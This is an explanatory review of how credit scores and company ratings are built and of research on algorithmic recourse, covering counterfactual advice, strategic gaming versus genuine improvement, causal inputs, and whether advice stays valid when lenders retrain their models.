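# Advice drawn from scoring models: whether changing reported inputs improves a rating, and when it helps or harms

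## How scores are made and how advice is drawn from them

A credit score is a number or grade that predicts whether a person or company will repay its debts. Lenders use scores to decide whom to lend to, how much and at what interest rate. In the United States, landlords and insurers also use them. A scoring model is a rule or trained program that turns reported facts about the borrower, called inputs, into a score, a grade or a yes-or-no decision. Inputs include income, total debt and lines in a financial statement. The outcome is the event the score should predict, usually repayment.

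Anyone who can run a scoring model can also use it to give advice, by searching for changes to the inputs that would produce the result a borrower wants. Following this advice should improve the score, but it may not make the borrower more likely to repay. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the model arrives at its score.

### Consumer credit scores

*What is a credit score?*, a guide from the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, lists the usual inputs to a credit score: a person's record of paying bills, unpaid debt, the number, type and age of loan accounts, the share of available credit in use, new applications for credit, and any foreclosure, bankruptcy or debt sent to collection.

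The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes how a modeller turns such facts into points. The modeller takes a sample of credit records from one date and looks up how the same people had paid 18 to 24 months later. The sample needs plenty of defaults, at least 1,500 by a traditional rule of thumb. The modeller then cuts each input into ranges. Credit utilisation, the balance on a card divided by its limit, might become three: above 90 per cent, 50 to 90 per cent, and below 50 per cent. A logistic regression, which fits the logarithm of the odds of good to bad accounts as a weighted sum of the inputs, supplies a number of points for each range. The score is their sum:

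score = points(input 1) + points(input 2) + … + points(input k)

Here k is typically between 8 and 15, and the modeller converts the total to a familiar scale such as 300 to 850. An input changes the score only when it moves into a different range. With the three ranges above, paying a card down from 89 to 51 per cent of its limit earns no points, but paying it down further to 49 per cent earns the full difference in points between two ranges.

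FICO (2026), the company that produces the most widely used American credit score, attributes about 35 per cent of the score to payment history, 30 per cent to amounts owed, 15 per cent to length of credit history, and 10 per cent each to the mix of credit types and to new credit. Income does not affect the score because credit reports do not contain it, though a lender may ask about it separately.

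Modellers use judgement to pick the inputs and to check that the fitted relationships look reasonable, but nobody uses judgement to set an individual score. Each lender then uses its own judgement to set a cut-off. In FICO's example, one lender keeps its lowest rates for scores above 730 and another for scores above 760.

These scores sort people well by risk. The Federal Reserve Board reports the company's own figures: about 40 per cent of new accounts went seriously bad among people scoring below 520, against less than 1 per cent among people scoring 760 or more. But those people got their scores through ordinary borrowing and paying, so the figures don't show how risky someone is after deliberately raising a score from 520 to 760. The Board notes that high utilisation may reflect a setback such as a loss of income. A borrower can reduce utilisation without recovering that income.

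### Bank grades and agency ratings

A bank's internal grade is its own ranking of a borrower's risk, and how much judgement goes into it depends on the size of the loan. Banks can grade their many consumer loans almost entirely by statistical score. For the few multimillion-dollar loans to larger businesses, the Federal Reserve Board found in 2007 that loan officers' judgement was still the only practical approach, because the borrowers' circumstances were too particular for a standard formula. Officers often apply hurdles, such as a maximum debt-to-income ratio, and may reject an application at the first one it fails. A points system lets strength in one area offset weakness in another. The same change to an applicant's figures can therefore determine the outcome under one system and barely affect it under the other.

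Rating agencies openly combine formula and judgement when they rate companies. Ratings of BBB- and better are investment grade, and those below are speculative grade. *Corporate Methodology* (2024) sets out the steps followed by S&P Global Ratings, one of the largest agencies. Analysts first assess business risk on a six-point scale, based on the risk of the industry, the risk of the countries the company works in, and its competitive position. They then assess financial risk, also on six points, mainly from ratios of cash flow and debt. A lookup table combines the two into an "anchor". For example, a company with a "fair" business profile has an anchor of bbb- if its financial risk is "modest" and bb+ if it is "intermediate", so a change in its debt ratios that moves it one step on the financial risk scale can take it from investment grade to speculative grade, or back.

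The analysts then adjust the anchor for diversification, capital structure, financial policy, liquidity, and management and governance, each of which can move it by one or more notches. A final comparison with similar companies can move it another notch, based on the agency's "holistic view" of the company's credit. Support from a parent group or a government can change the result again. S&P Global Ratings' *Sector-Specific Corporate Methodology* (2025) adds detailed guidance for 41 sectors.

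The financial ratios are the most mechanical part of a rating, and S&P says they weigh more heavily for speculative-grade companies than for investment-grade ones. They are also the part an outsider can imitate. A researcher who wants to advise a company on its rating cannot test changes on the agency's committee, but can fit a model to past ratings and published accounts and search that model for changes that improve the predicted rating. The advice then rests on an approximation of the agency's method, which is another possible source of error.

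### From a score to advice

The modern literature on such advice starts from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which suggested telling a rejected applicant, for example, that the lender refused the loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the model's result, without describing how the model works. Wachter and colleagues intended such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better one next time.

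To find the statement, they search for a new set of inputs x′ that brings the model's result close to the target y′ while staying close to the applicant's real inputs x. In symbols, they minimise

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + distance(x, x′)

where f is the model, and they increase the weight λ until the result is near enough to the target. The choice of distance does a lot of work. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test. With plain squared distance the search proposed fractional and negative values for race. Once they forced race to be one of the two categories in the data, it proposed for every black student that the student become white. That is useful evidence about the network and useless as advice.

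Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, dealt with this by making the set of permitted changes part of the problem. They define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that the person can actually alter, such as income as opposed to age. Algorithmic recourse has since become the usual name for advice to a scored person or company on what to change to get a better result. Write x for the current inputs, d for the change, and A(x) for the changes open to this person. The basic problem is then:

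minimise cost(d; x), over all d in A(x), subject to f(x + d) = the desired result

If the problem has a solution, it is the smallest change that would get the person a favorable decision. If it has none, the person has no recourse under the model. Ustun and colleagues measure the size of a change by how far it moves a person relative to everyone else, so going from the 50th to the 75th percentile of an input counts as 0.25.

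The search uses a cost function, a list of permitted changes and a model, but not the actual outcome, usually written y. It would run the same way if the model predicted repayment from star signs. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their counterfactual statements describe what a model "believes", which need not match reality, and that one can make them without knowing what causes what. In their example, someone might trust a person for being a Capricorn, and "if you were not a Capricorn I would not trust you" would be a valid counterfactual explanation.

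Ordinary credit data produce cases nearly as odd. Ustun and colleagues fitted a standard model to credit records to predict financial distress within two years, then listed changes that would turn a refusal into an approval for one 28-year-old. These changes, alone or in combination, included opening a twelfth credit line, raising utilisation from 35.89 to 36.63 per cent, and having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. No lender thinks that a late payment makes a borrower safer. Inputs in credit records overlap heavily, and a weight fitted alongside many others can have the wrong sign. A careful builder of scorecards would probably have caught this error, but the search could not, because the change met its goal of turning a refusal into an approval.

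Advice also depends on the choice of model, even between models that predict about equally well. Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, trained four kinds of model on 9,870 applications for home-equity credit, and all four were right between 71 and 74 per cent of the time. Yet the average explanation changed 1.5 inputs under one model and almost nine under another. Ustun and colleagues, using data on 30,000 credit card customers, varied a setting that prunes inputs from the model. Test error barely changed, but the shift that the median person needed rose from 20 percentiles to 39, and some people lost all recourse because the model counted a past default against them. An applicant who gets a long and difficult list of changes may therefore learn little about their own finances, because the list also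 depends on the lender's modelling choices.

Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, uses an exam to show the difference between explanation and advice. A student answers five of ten multiple-choice questions correctly and fails. Answering "A" to question 3 and "B" to question 6 would have brought a pass, which explains the fail but doesn't help the student prepare for next week's resit. For that, the student needs to learn derivatives and integrals. Beretta also lists constraints that researchers commonly add when generating advice. The changes should be feasible, look like realistic data, be few in number, offer real alternatives, and survive small disturbances. These constraints make the advice easier to follow and more likely to hold, but they don't require the person to become a better risk.

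Advice is valid if someone who follows it gets the promised result when scored again. The basic problem guarantees this only for a fixed f and a change of exactly d. Wachter and colleagues limit their claim to models that vary little over time or that the lender freezes for the applicant. They also warn that changing one input may change others, as when a higher income comes with a change of career. Ustun and colleagues add that a person who sees only part of the model may undo the benefit by altering an input the list left out. Lenders do not usually freeze their models, and the Federal Reserve Board describes re-estimation every couple of years as typical. Such retraining, which fits the model again on newer data, can move the boundary between approval and refusal while the borrower is still working towards it.

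### One ratio, three ways to lower it

An example shows the harm the missing outcome can cause. Debt-to-EBITDA is a company's total debt divided by its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and it is a main input to company ratings. Suppose a company has debt of 400 million and EBITDA of 100 million. Its ratio is 4.0, and the model gives a better grade at 3.5 or below. Three different changes could lower the ratio to 3.5.

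| Action | Debt owed | Debt reported | EBITDA | Ratio the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 | 100 | 4.0 |
| Repay 50 of debt | 350 | 350 | 100 | 3.5 |
| Cut research spending by 14.3 | 400 | 400 | 114.3 | 3.5 |
| Move 50 of debt out of the reported figure | 400 | 350 | 100 | 3.5 |

The model treats the last three rows alike, so a search for the cheapest change could select moving debt, which may cost the company little more than the lawyers' fees.

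The lenders' position differs from row to row. After the repayment, the same earnings support a smaller debt, so default is less likely unless the company emptied its cash reserve to repay. This is improvement, a change that raises the score and also makes the outcome itself better. Moving the 50 off the balance sheet changes only the reported number, since the company's earnings and what it owes stay the same. This is gaming, a change that raises the score but leaves the outcome no better. Gaming can be lawful, for instance where accounting rules allow the company to keep the 50 off its balance sheet. If the rules require the company to report the 50 and it doesn't, it has stated an input falsely, a form of gaming called misreporting.

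The research cut is harder to classify. The extra 14.3 a year is real money, and a lender whose loan falls due in two years may well be safer for it. A lender with a ten-year loan may be worse off if the cancelled projects would have produced what the company was selling by then. If the research would have produced nothing useful, the cut is an improvement for both. The same action can therefore be improvement or gaming, depending on facts that the ratio does not contain and on when one judges it. Much of the disagreement over real companies is about cases like this one, and far less is about plain concealment. The answer depends on whether the changed input helps cause repayment (a causal input) or is merely a sign of it (an effect input).

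A human rater has some room to treat the three rows differently. S&P Global Ratings makes its own adjustments to the financial figures that companies report. An analyst who added the 50 back would return the ratio to 4.0, and the company would have gained nothing from its legal fees. An analyst could also mark down the competitive position of a company that had stopped doing research. A model that uses only the reported ratio cannot make either adjustment.

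Ustun and colleagues also saw a danger to the borrower. If a model correctly predicts that a consumer will default, and the consumer learns how to change the prediction without becoming better able to pay, they end up with a loan they cannot repay. If the advice also made repayment more likely, both lender and borrower would gain. Ustun and colleagues suggest keeping only the changes that are likely to improve repayment as well, which would require estimating each change's effect on repayment, and their method does not do this. They also point out that, despite fears of gaming, American law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and credit bureaus offer consumers simulators that show which actions would change their score.

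When many borrowers take the third route, the measure becomes less informative. The British economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. He was writing about the links between the money supply and the rest of the economy, which had looked dependable until policy began to rely on them. Goodhart's law is now better known in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. In the example, a reported ratio of 3.5 would come to cover both companies that owe 3.5 times their earnings and companies that owe 4.0 times, so lenders would learn less from it. But the law describes only a tendency, and if every company reached 3.5 by repaying debt, the ratio could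 go on predicting default as well as before.

### Four questions for the evidence

A list of changes has no effect on anyone who ignores it, cannot afford it or carries out only half of it. A computer test that applies the changes to a row of data assumes that people follow the advice in full.

Advice is valid if following it raises the score at the next evaluation. It can fail because the lender has retrained its model, other inputs have changed in the meantime, or a human rater has looked beyond the reported figure.

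Only repayment or default can show whether the outcome improves, and both take years to observe. A higher score is weak evidence of improvement, since all three companies in the example would score higher.

The lender who relied on the 3.5 bears part of the risk that the company moved out of its accounts, and so do the company's existing creditors. Later applicants may also face a stricter cut-off because of what earlier borrowers did.

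## What theory says about gaming and improvement

Researchers use mathematical models to work out how people respond to a scoring rule and how the scorer then responds to them. The conclusions depend on assumptions about the effort and expense of changing an input, what people know, and what their actions affect, so the models cannot show how often borrowers game a real credit score. Much of the disagreement between the models comes from whether they assume that someone who raises their score also becomes more likely to repay.

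### A game between lender and applicant

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set out the basic game. The scorer moves first and publishes a rule f, which accepts or refuses each set of inputs. Each person starts with inputs x and may change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Counting acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0, the person picks the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

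The scorer sees only the changed inputs, x′, but wants its decisions to match what people deserved on their original inputs. In the paper's example, children whose parents own many books do better at school. If schools used the number of books for admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads. In this model, nothing people do changes their true outcome, so every change is gaming.

Suppose a lender accepts scores of 600 and above, and only applicants who start at 600 or more are qualified. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant and each extra point costs 0.01, so nobody will pay for more than 100 points. Someone at 550 pays 0.50 to reach 600 and gains 0.50 overall. Assuming that applicants who would just break even also raise their scores, the lender accepts every unqualified applicant who started at 500 or above.

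The lender can undo this by raising the cutoff to 700. Someone who starts at 600 would have to pay 1.00 to reach it, exactly what the loan is worth, while someone at 599 would have to pay 1.01. Loans again go only to people who start at 600 or above, but a qualified person at 650, who used to pay nothing, now pays 0.50 to raise their score and get the same loan.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a raised bar works whenever costs are "separable", which means that the cost of a move is the cost of the new position less the value of the old one:

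c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}

Buying books fits this form. The scorer can then reduce all the inputs to a single number, the cost of reaching a position, and look for the best cutoff. With enough past examples, this gets as close as the scorer likes to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. The result also requires that the scorer knows the costs and that people know the rule and respond in their own best interest. But in tests on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were only roughly right and spammers gamed less than the theory predicted.

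### Who pays for the higher bar

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measured the burden that the raised bar places on qualified people. This "social burden" is the least that each qualified person would have to spend to be accepted, averaged across the group. For example, if 400 applicants have scores spread evenly between 400 and 800, 200 of them are qualified.

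| Bar | Unqualified people accepted | Qualified people refused | Social burden | Average amount qualified people spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 650 | 50 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 700 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 750 | 0 | 50 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The last two columns differ at 750 because the 50 qualified people between 600 and 650 give up, but social burden still includes the effort they would have needed. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) proposes counting only the effort that qualified people actually put in. By that measure, a bar of 750 appears to require no more effort than one of 700.

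Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off in the first three rows is general. Once people have responded, any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary bar of 600 also puts a higher burden on qualified people. A lender that cares only about accuracy will choose 700. They argue that a bar between 600 and 700 will often be better for everyone taken together, for example when an aid organisation is choosing whom to help after a disaster and the people in real need find it hardest to improve their applications.

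The proof assumes that changing to inputs associated with better repayment always costs something, and that any other change is free. It also measures accuracy against each person's original outcome, so in the model, spending money to raise a score never makes anyone more likely to repay. If some of that spending did make people more likely to repay, part of the burden would be an investment.

Milli and colleagues show that a higher score cutoff widens the gap in burden between two groups if the qualified members of one group start with lower scores, or if that group finds it harder to raise their scores. They checked the first condition on 301,536 American credit scores and found that, among borrowers who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. The gap in burden grew with the cutoff under every assumption they tried about how hard it is to gain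 a point. Because they assumed that difficulty rather than measuring it, the calculation shows the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to its size.

Unequal costs also lead to wrong decisions. Suppose group A pays 0.01 a point and group B, with less money to spare, finds each point twice as costly. Members of A can afford 100 points and members of B only 50. The bar that restores the right selection is 700 for A and 650 for B. A lender that must use one bar for everybody might settle on 680. It will accept unqualified members of A who start between 580 and 600, and refuse qualified members of B who start between 600 and 630. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that in their model, a lender using any bar worth choosing will wrongly accept only people from the group with lower costs and wrongly refuse only people from the group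 with higher costs.

Subsidizing group B's costs can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the lender starts with a bar of 650, then offers to pay half of group B's costs. Both groups can now afford 100 points, so the lender can raise the bar to 700 and make no mistakes. A member of B at 620 used to buy 30 points for 0.60 and now has to buy 80 points, which cost 0.80 even at half price. A member at 650 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.50. Members of A between 600 and 700 also pay more, and the unqualified ones between 550 and 600 lose their loans. Nobody in either group gains. Hu and colleagues prove that a lender that chooses a subsidy in its own interest can produce this result, and add that it can avoid doing so by leaving its standard unchanged.

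A subsidy can pay for gaming. In *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025), however, the subsidy lowers only the cost of following the lender's advice, not the cost of manipulation. A large enough subsidy then narrows the gaps between groups in what people pay and in how many follow the advice. Whether a subsidy helps therefore depends partly on whether the lender can subsidize following the advice without also subsidizing manipulation.

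### Causal inputs and effect inputs

All the effort described so far has been wasted. Whether effort spent changing a real input is also wasted depends on how that input relates to the outcome. In this diagram, an arrow means "helps to determine".

```
spare income ---> ability to repay ---> card utilisation
     |                                        |
     +--------------->  score  <--------------+
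```

Spare income is a causal input. Someone who earns more or spends less raises both their score and their ability to repay. In this example, card utilisation is an effect input, because people who can easily repay tend to keep it low. Someone who persuades the bank to raise their card's limit lowers their utilisation but still owes the same amount. A model fitted to past records will use both inputs, because both predicted repayment before anyone tried to change them.

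An input can also predict the outcome because something unmeasured causes both. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives the example of car insurance. If defensive drivers tend to own minivans, a model will rate minivan owners as low risks. A reckless driver can then buy a minivan and get a better rating without driving any better. If many do so, minivans stop predicting safe driving. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) traces the problem to omitted variable bias, a familiar statistical error in which a model lacks data on the real cause and gives weight to measured inputs that correlate with it. People can then change those inputs without changing the cause.

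Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turned the distinction into a definition:

improvement(f) = average outcome after people respond to f − average outcome before

They say that the rule f induces improvement if the difference is positive and gaming if it is not. In their example, a software company prefers job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better programmers, or good programmers may be more inclined to contribute. The company's records could look the same in both cases, but rewarding contributions raises skill only in the first.

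Miller and colleagues show that a scoring rule can encourage improvement even if it uses only an effect input. This happens when changing the cause and the effect together is easier than changing the effect alone. If a bank refuses to raise anyone's card limit, the easiest way to lower utilisation may be to pay off debt, which does make the borrower safer. The same input can encourage gaming at a bank that raises limits readily.

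The paper's main theorem explains why good incentives are hard to design from records alone. Suppose a procedure could take any set of records and any list of costs, and either return a rule that induces improvement or report that none exists. That procedure could also show which of two linked inputs, A and B, causes the other. A designer would name B as the outcome and set the costs so that people will change only A. If A causes B, some change to A would improve B, so the procedure must return a rule. If B causes A, changing A cannot affect B, so the procedure must report that no rule exists. Repeating this for each link would give the direction of every arrow in the diagram.

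Ordinary records are not always enough to determine those directions, because many different diagrams can fit the same data. So no procedure that uses only these records can always find a rule that induces improvement. Anyone who reliably finds one must have causal knowledge from another source, perhaps an experiment or familiarity with the business.

The proof assumes that every cause can be changed in at least one way that improves its effect on average, that no hidden factor drives two variables, and that people respond at least roughly in their own interest. Miller and colleagues note that the theorem does not rule out causal research, and a lender could still find a good rule by luck. They also show that assuming the kind of costs that Milli and colleagues used already requires causal knowledge. If you know that a change is free because it does not improve the outcome, you know that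 the input you changed is not a cause.

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) considers a scorer who does not know at first which inputs affect the outcome. Gaming is useful in this case because people's responses to the score act as an experiment that helps the scorer find out. For example, a lender could start rewarding low utilisation, wait for borrowers to lower theirs, and see whether they default less often. If they don't, utilisation was only correlated with default.

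However, during the experiment the lender makes bad loans while it waits to see who defaults, and borrowers spend money on changes that turn out to be worthless. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out that this approach learns by indirect experiment while scoring continues, and that it covers only regression, where the model predicts a quantity, and not yes-or-no decisions.

### When a rule can reward honest effort

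Even a scorer who knows which actions are good can reward them only through inputs that other actions can also change. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when the scorer can still encourage the good actions. In its model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more inputs at a known rate, and the scorer sees only the inputs.

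Their example is a teacher who grades a test and some homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If both count equally, the student studies, because an hour of studying raises both marks for a total of 4 points, while an hour of cheating or copying raises only one mark, by 3.

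The general condition asks how much other effort it would take to replace the wanted effort. To match one hour of studying on both marks, the student needs two thirds of an hour of cheating and two thirds of an hour of copying, which is 4/3 hours in all. That is a bad exchange. Now suppose cheating and copying add 5 points an hour. Two fifths of an hour of each will do, and the student has a fifth of an hour left to push both marks higher still. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks can then make studying worthwhile. For a wanted action j, Kleinberg and Raghavan define

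κⱼ = the least total effort, over all mixes of actions, that raises every input at least as much as one unit of action j

κⱼ is never above 1, because doing j itself is one of the possible mixes. If κⱼ equals 1, some scoring rule will lead the person to put all their effort into j. If it is below 1, no scoring rule will lead them to put any effort into j. A similar test covers combinations of several wanted actions. If any rule that rewards higher inputs can lead people to take the wanted actions, a weighted sum of the inputs can too, so a scorer doesn't need a more complicated formula for this purpose.

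The condition suggests rating a company on both its reported debt and the interest it must keep paying. Repaying debt lowers both. If moving debt out of the accounts lowers only the reported debt, looking at both figures makes repayment more attractive than looking at reported debt alone would. This fails if the company can disguise the interest as easily as the debt.

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the scorer knows how effort turns into inputs and which kinds of effort deserve encouragement. Miller and colleagues point out that the scorer has to get this causal knowledge from somewhere. A scorer who gets this wrong may encourage something harmful. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks on risk scores in child welfare, which count a family's use of food stamps and public housing. Such a score may lead families to avoid help that they need. Kleinberg and Raghavan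 also assume that people find their best response, and leave mistakes and biases for later work.

### Whether advice makes decisions less accurate

In the models above, people work out their own responses. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) examines how accuracy changes when the lender gives advice. The usual methods recommend the smallest change that would get an applicant approved, so they move people only as far as the approval threshold. If the model is accurate and both kinds of mistake count equally, an applicant at the threshold is as likely to default as to repay. Advice therefore moves people from a region where the lender was fairly sure of its decision to the threshold, where it is least sure.

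In the example of the 400 applicants, those who start below 560 have a 10 per cent chance of repaying and those who start above 640 have a 90 per cent chance. Between those scores the chance rises evenly, passing 50 per cent at 600. With a bar of 600 and no advice, the lender can expect to make 56 mistakes, refusing 28 people who would have repaid and accepting 28 who default. If everyone within 100 points of the bar then follows advice to reach it, the number of mistakes depends on whether their chances of repaying rise with their scores.

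| Bar | Mistakes if only the scores change | Mistakes if chances of repaying rise with the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 120 | 88 |
| 650 | 80 | 40 |
| 700 | 56 | 48 |

Suppose a lender accepts applicants who score at least 600, and advice raises 100 people from between 500 and 600 to that cutoff. On average, 18 of them would have repaid without the advice, so refusing them all meant 18 mistakes. If only their scores change, the lender accepts them all and 82 default. If they become as safe as other people at 600, 50 default. The borrowers are then much safer, but the lender makes 50 mistakes by accepting them, compared with 18 when it refused them.

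Fokkema and colleagues prove that advice makes decisions less accurate for any model that is already as accurate as possible, however many people follow it, provided that the lender keeps the bar fixed and the advice takes applicants only as far as that bar. In their example, with two overlapping groups of applicants, the error rate rises from about 10 to 50 per cent if people don't truly improve, as expected, but it also rises to 31 per cent if they do. This second result is the paper's main contribution, since it means that even advice built entirely on causal inputs can make decisions less accurate.

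How much this matters depends on the consequences of a mistake. Of the 100 people who moved and improved, 50 now repay, compared with 18 who would have before. A lender that earns as much on a good loan as it loses on a bad one breaks even on these 100 loans, just as it did by refusing them, even though it now makes more mistakes. The 50 who default may be worse off than if the lender had refused them, while the 50 who repay have a loan they can afford. Fokkema and colleagues measure only accuracy, and say that giving lenders and borrowers separate losses might lead to different conclusions.

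The lender also makes more mistakes because the advice stops at the bar. If the same 100 people followed advice to reach 640, where 90 per cent repay, the lender would make only 10 mistakes among them. But anyone starting below 540 would have to spend more to reach 640 than the loan is worth to them.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial data and on three real data sets, two of them about credit. Error rates rose in most tests. On census data, advice found by the method of Wachter and colleagues raised the error rate of one small neural network from 16 to 27 per cent. One exception was another kind of model, gradient-boosted trees, whose error rate fell from 15 to 5 per cent with the same method. One of the credit data sets contained so few bad outcomes that the results were inconclusive. Nobody in these data had followed any advice, so a separate model supplied the outcomes,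 on the assumption that people who change their inputs truly change their chances. The tests therefore check the theorem on realistic patterns of data, but not that assumption.

A lender that expects people to follow its advice can raise its cutoff score in advance, as in the original game. If only scores change, a cutoff of 700 brings mistakes back to 56, the same as with no advice, and the applicants' effort gains them nothing. If chances of repaying rise too, mistakes fall to 48. The same 200 people get loans as before, but those who started between 600 and 700 have to become safer first. This is the only case where Fokkema and colleagues' theory predicts that advice makes decisions more accurate, and the burden falls on qualified borrowers.

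Many real actions fall between improvement and gaming. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, model a single action that combines the two. In their model, people who change their inputs become as likely to repay as those who already had those inputs, as in the right-hand column of the table. Someone who goes from 550 to 600 raises their chance of repaying from 10 to 50 per cent. They have improved, but they have also got past the bar while still as likely to default as to repay.

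For a score built on one input, Shrivastava and colleagues place the most accurate bar between the original one and the fully raised one. In the example, it is 650, or anywhere from 640 to 660. People who start between 550 and 600 find it worth moving up to a bar of 650 and become good risks, but if the bar is 700 they give up and remain poor risks. A lender that ignored improvement would choose the fully raised bar of 700 and make 48 mistakes, compared with a minimum of 40. A lender that ignored people's responses altogether would stay at 600 and make 88. Shrivastava and colleagues reach the same ranking in general terms, and recommend the fully raised bar when the lender cannot estimate how repayment depends on the inputs.

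The model's results all depend on the assumption that past links between inputs and repayment still hold after people change those inputs. This is reasonable for a borrower who pays off debt, but wrong for one who only gets a higher card limit. The lender does not have to sort inputs into causes and effects, but only because the model assumes that raising any input helps, or at least does no harm. If the inputs are effects, the left-hand column applies and the best bar is 700.

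### The case for giving advice anyway

Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is not suitable for wide use unless it is beneficial nearly all the time. That standard is demanding, and it leaves out reasons for giving advice that are unrelated to error rates. People who are refused credit without explanation cannot plan around the refusal and have to guess what to change in their lives. A lender that knows what would change its decision but doesn't tell them has considerable power over them.

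Someone who spends a year paying down debt on a lender's advice has a fair claim to the result the lender described. According to König and colleagues, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argued in 2020 that lenders should guarantee recourse even if the model changes in the meantime. That is hard to promise because, as König and colleagues point out, if loans are limited and everybody improves, the approval threshold may rise and some people who did exactly as advised will still be turned down.

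The moral argument is weaker for advice that leads only to gaming. In the example, if a lender honoured such advice, 82 of the 100 people who followed it would default. König and colleagues would therefore limit advice to actions that improve the outcome. They would separately give a full explanation of the model to anyone who wants to contest a decision. An applicant may need to know that the model counts minivans in order to object to that.

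The word "gaming" usually reflects the scorer's point of view. Miller and colleagues cite work by Jenna Burrell and others, who argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise some control over a rule that governs them. Their argument is easiest to accept when the rule is at fault, as when a borrower with a sound record raises a card limit to offset a penalty that the model should not have applied.

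Advice may also change how lenders behave over time, which a game with one move per side cannot show. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models many lenders and borrowers who keep adjusting to one another as successful strategies spread. Lenders set a low, medium or high bar. Unqualified borrowers either fake their information with little effort or improve with more, and qualified borrowers decide whether to put extra effort into a stronger application than they should need. Without intervention, lenders tend to become strict, and qualified borrowers put in a lot of effort to satisfy them.

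In this model, it helps if lenders get better at detecting false information, or if strict lenders tell the people they refuse how to improve. With such advice, the market can go through a cycle in which lenders relax their standards, more borrowers start faking, lenders become strict again, and borrowers use the advice to improve. Faster retraining by lenders can leave the market in a state where gaming by unqualified borrowers prevails. The model leaves out the details of any actual scoring system and assumes that faking is easy and improvement is hard. Within those limits, lenders have their own reason to offer advice, since borrowers who know how to improve have less need to fake.

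## What simulations show when many people follow the advice

Retraining the model, the passage of time and competition for a limited number of loans can make advice invalid before a borrower reapplies. Advice can also become invalid because many people follow it, since their changed inputs become part of the data used to train the next model.

Researchers study these failures mostly by simulation. They take or invent a set of records, compute advice for everyone the model rejects, change the inputs as advised, and score the same people again.

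### When the lender updates its model

*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) was an early test of whether advice still works after a model is updated. The researchers fitted a model to one set of data and computed advice for the people it rejected. Then they fitted the same kind of model, with the same settings, to a second set and counted how many of the advised changes still led to approval. The second set came from a later period or another place, or was a corrected version of the first. Using data on credit, education and criminal justice, they found that all three kinds of update could invalidate the advice.

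They also proved that cheaper advice is more likely to fail. A search for the smallest change stops just past the line between refusal and approval, so a small movement of the line can undo it. For a linear model whose line shifts without tilting, they derive

share of advice that fails = 1 − e^(−ρδ)

where δ is how far the line moves against applicants and 1/ρ is how far past the old line the advice takes people on average. If advice overshoots by 5 points on average and the line moves up by 1 point, 18 per cent of it fails. If the line moves up by 5 points, 63 per cent fails. The formula assumes that the search is equally likely to stop at each step beyond the line. A search that finds the exact minimum doesn't overshoot at all, and then any upward movement is enough to defeat it.

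The obvious remedy is to aim further past the line. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, turned this into a method called ROAR. It looks for inputs x″ that minimise

(worst loss over all permitted changes to the model) + λ · cost(x, x″)

where the loss is high if the changed model would refuse x″. The method finds the permitted change to the model's weights that does most damage to the current proposal, adjusts the proposal to withstand it, and repeats until the proposal settles.

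Suppose a lender gives 2 points for each £1,000 of monthly income and 1 point for each £1,000 of savings, and requires 10 points. Someone with an income of £3,000 and savings of £2,000 has 8 points, so ordinary advice is to raise their income to £4,000. But if retraining might lower each weight by 0.2, they could follow that advice and have only 8.8 points. To reach 10 points in that worst case, they need an income of about £4,670, so the rise under the durable advice is two thirds larger.

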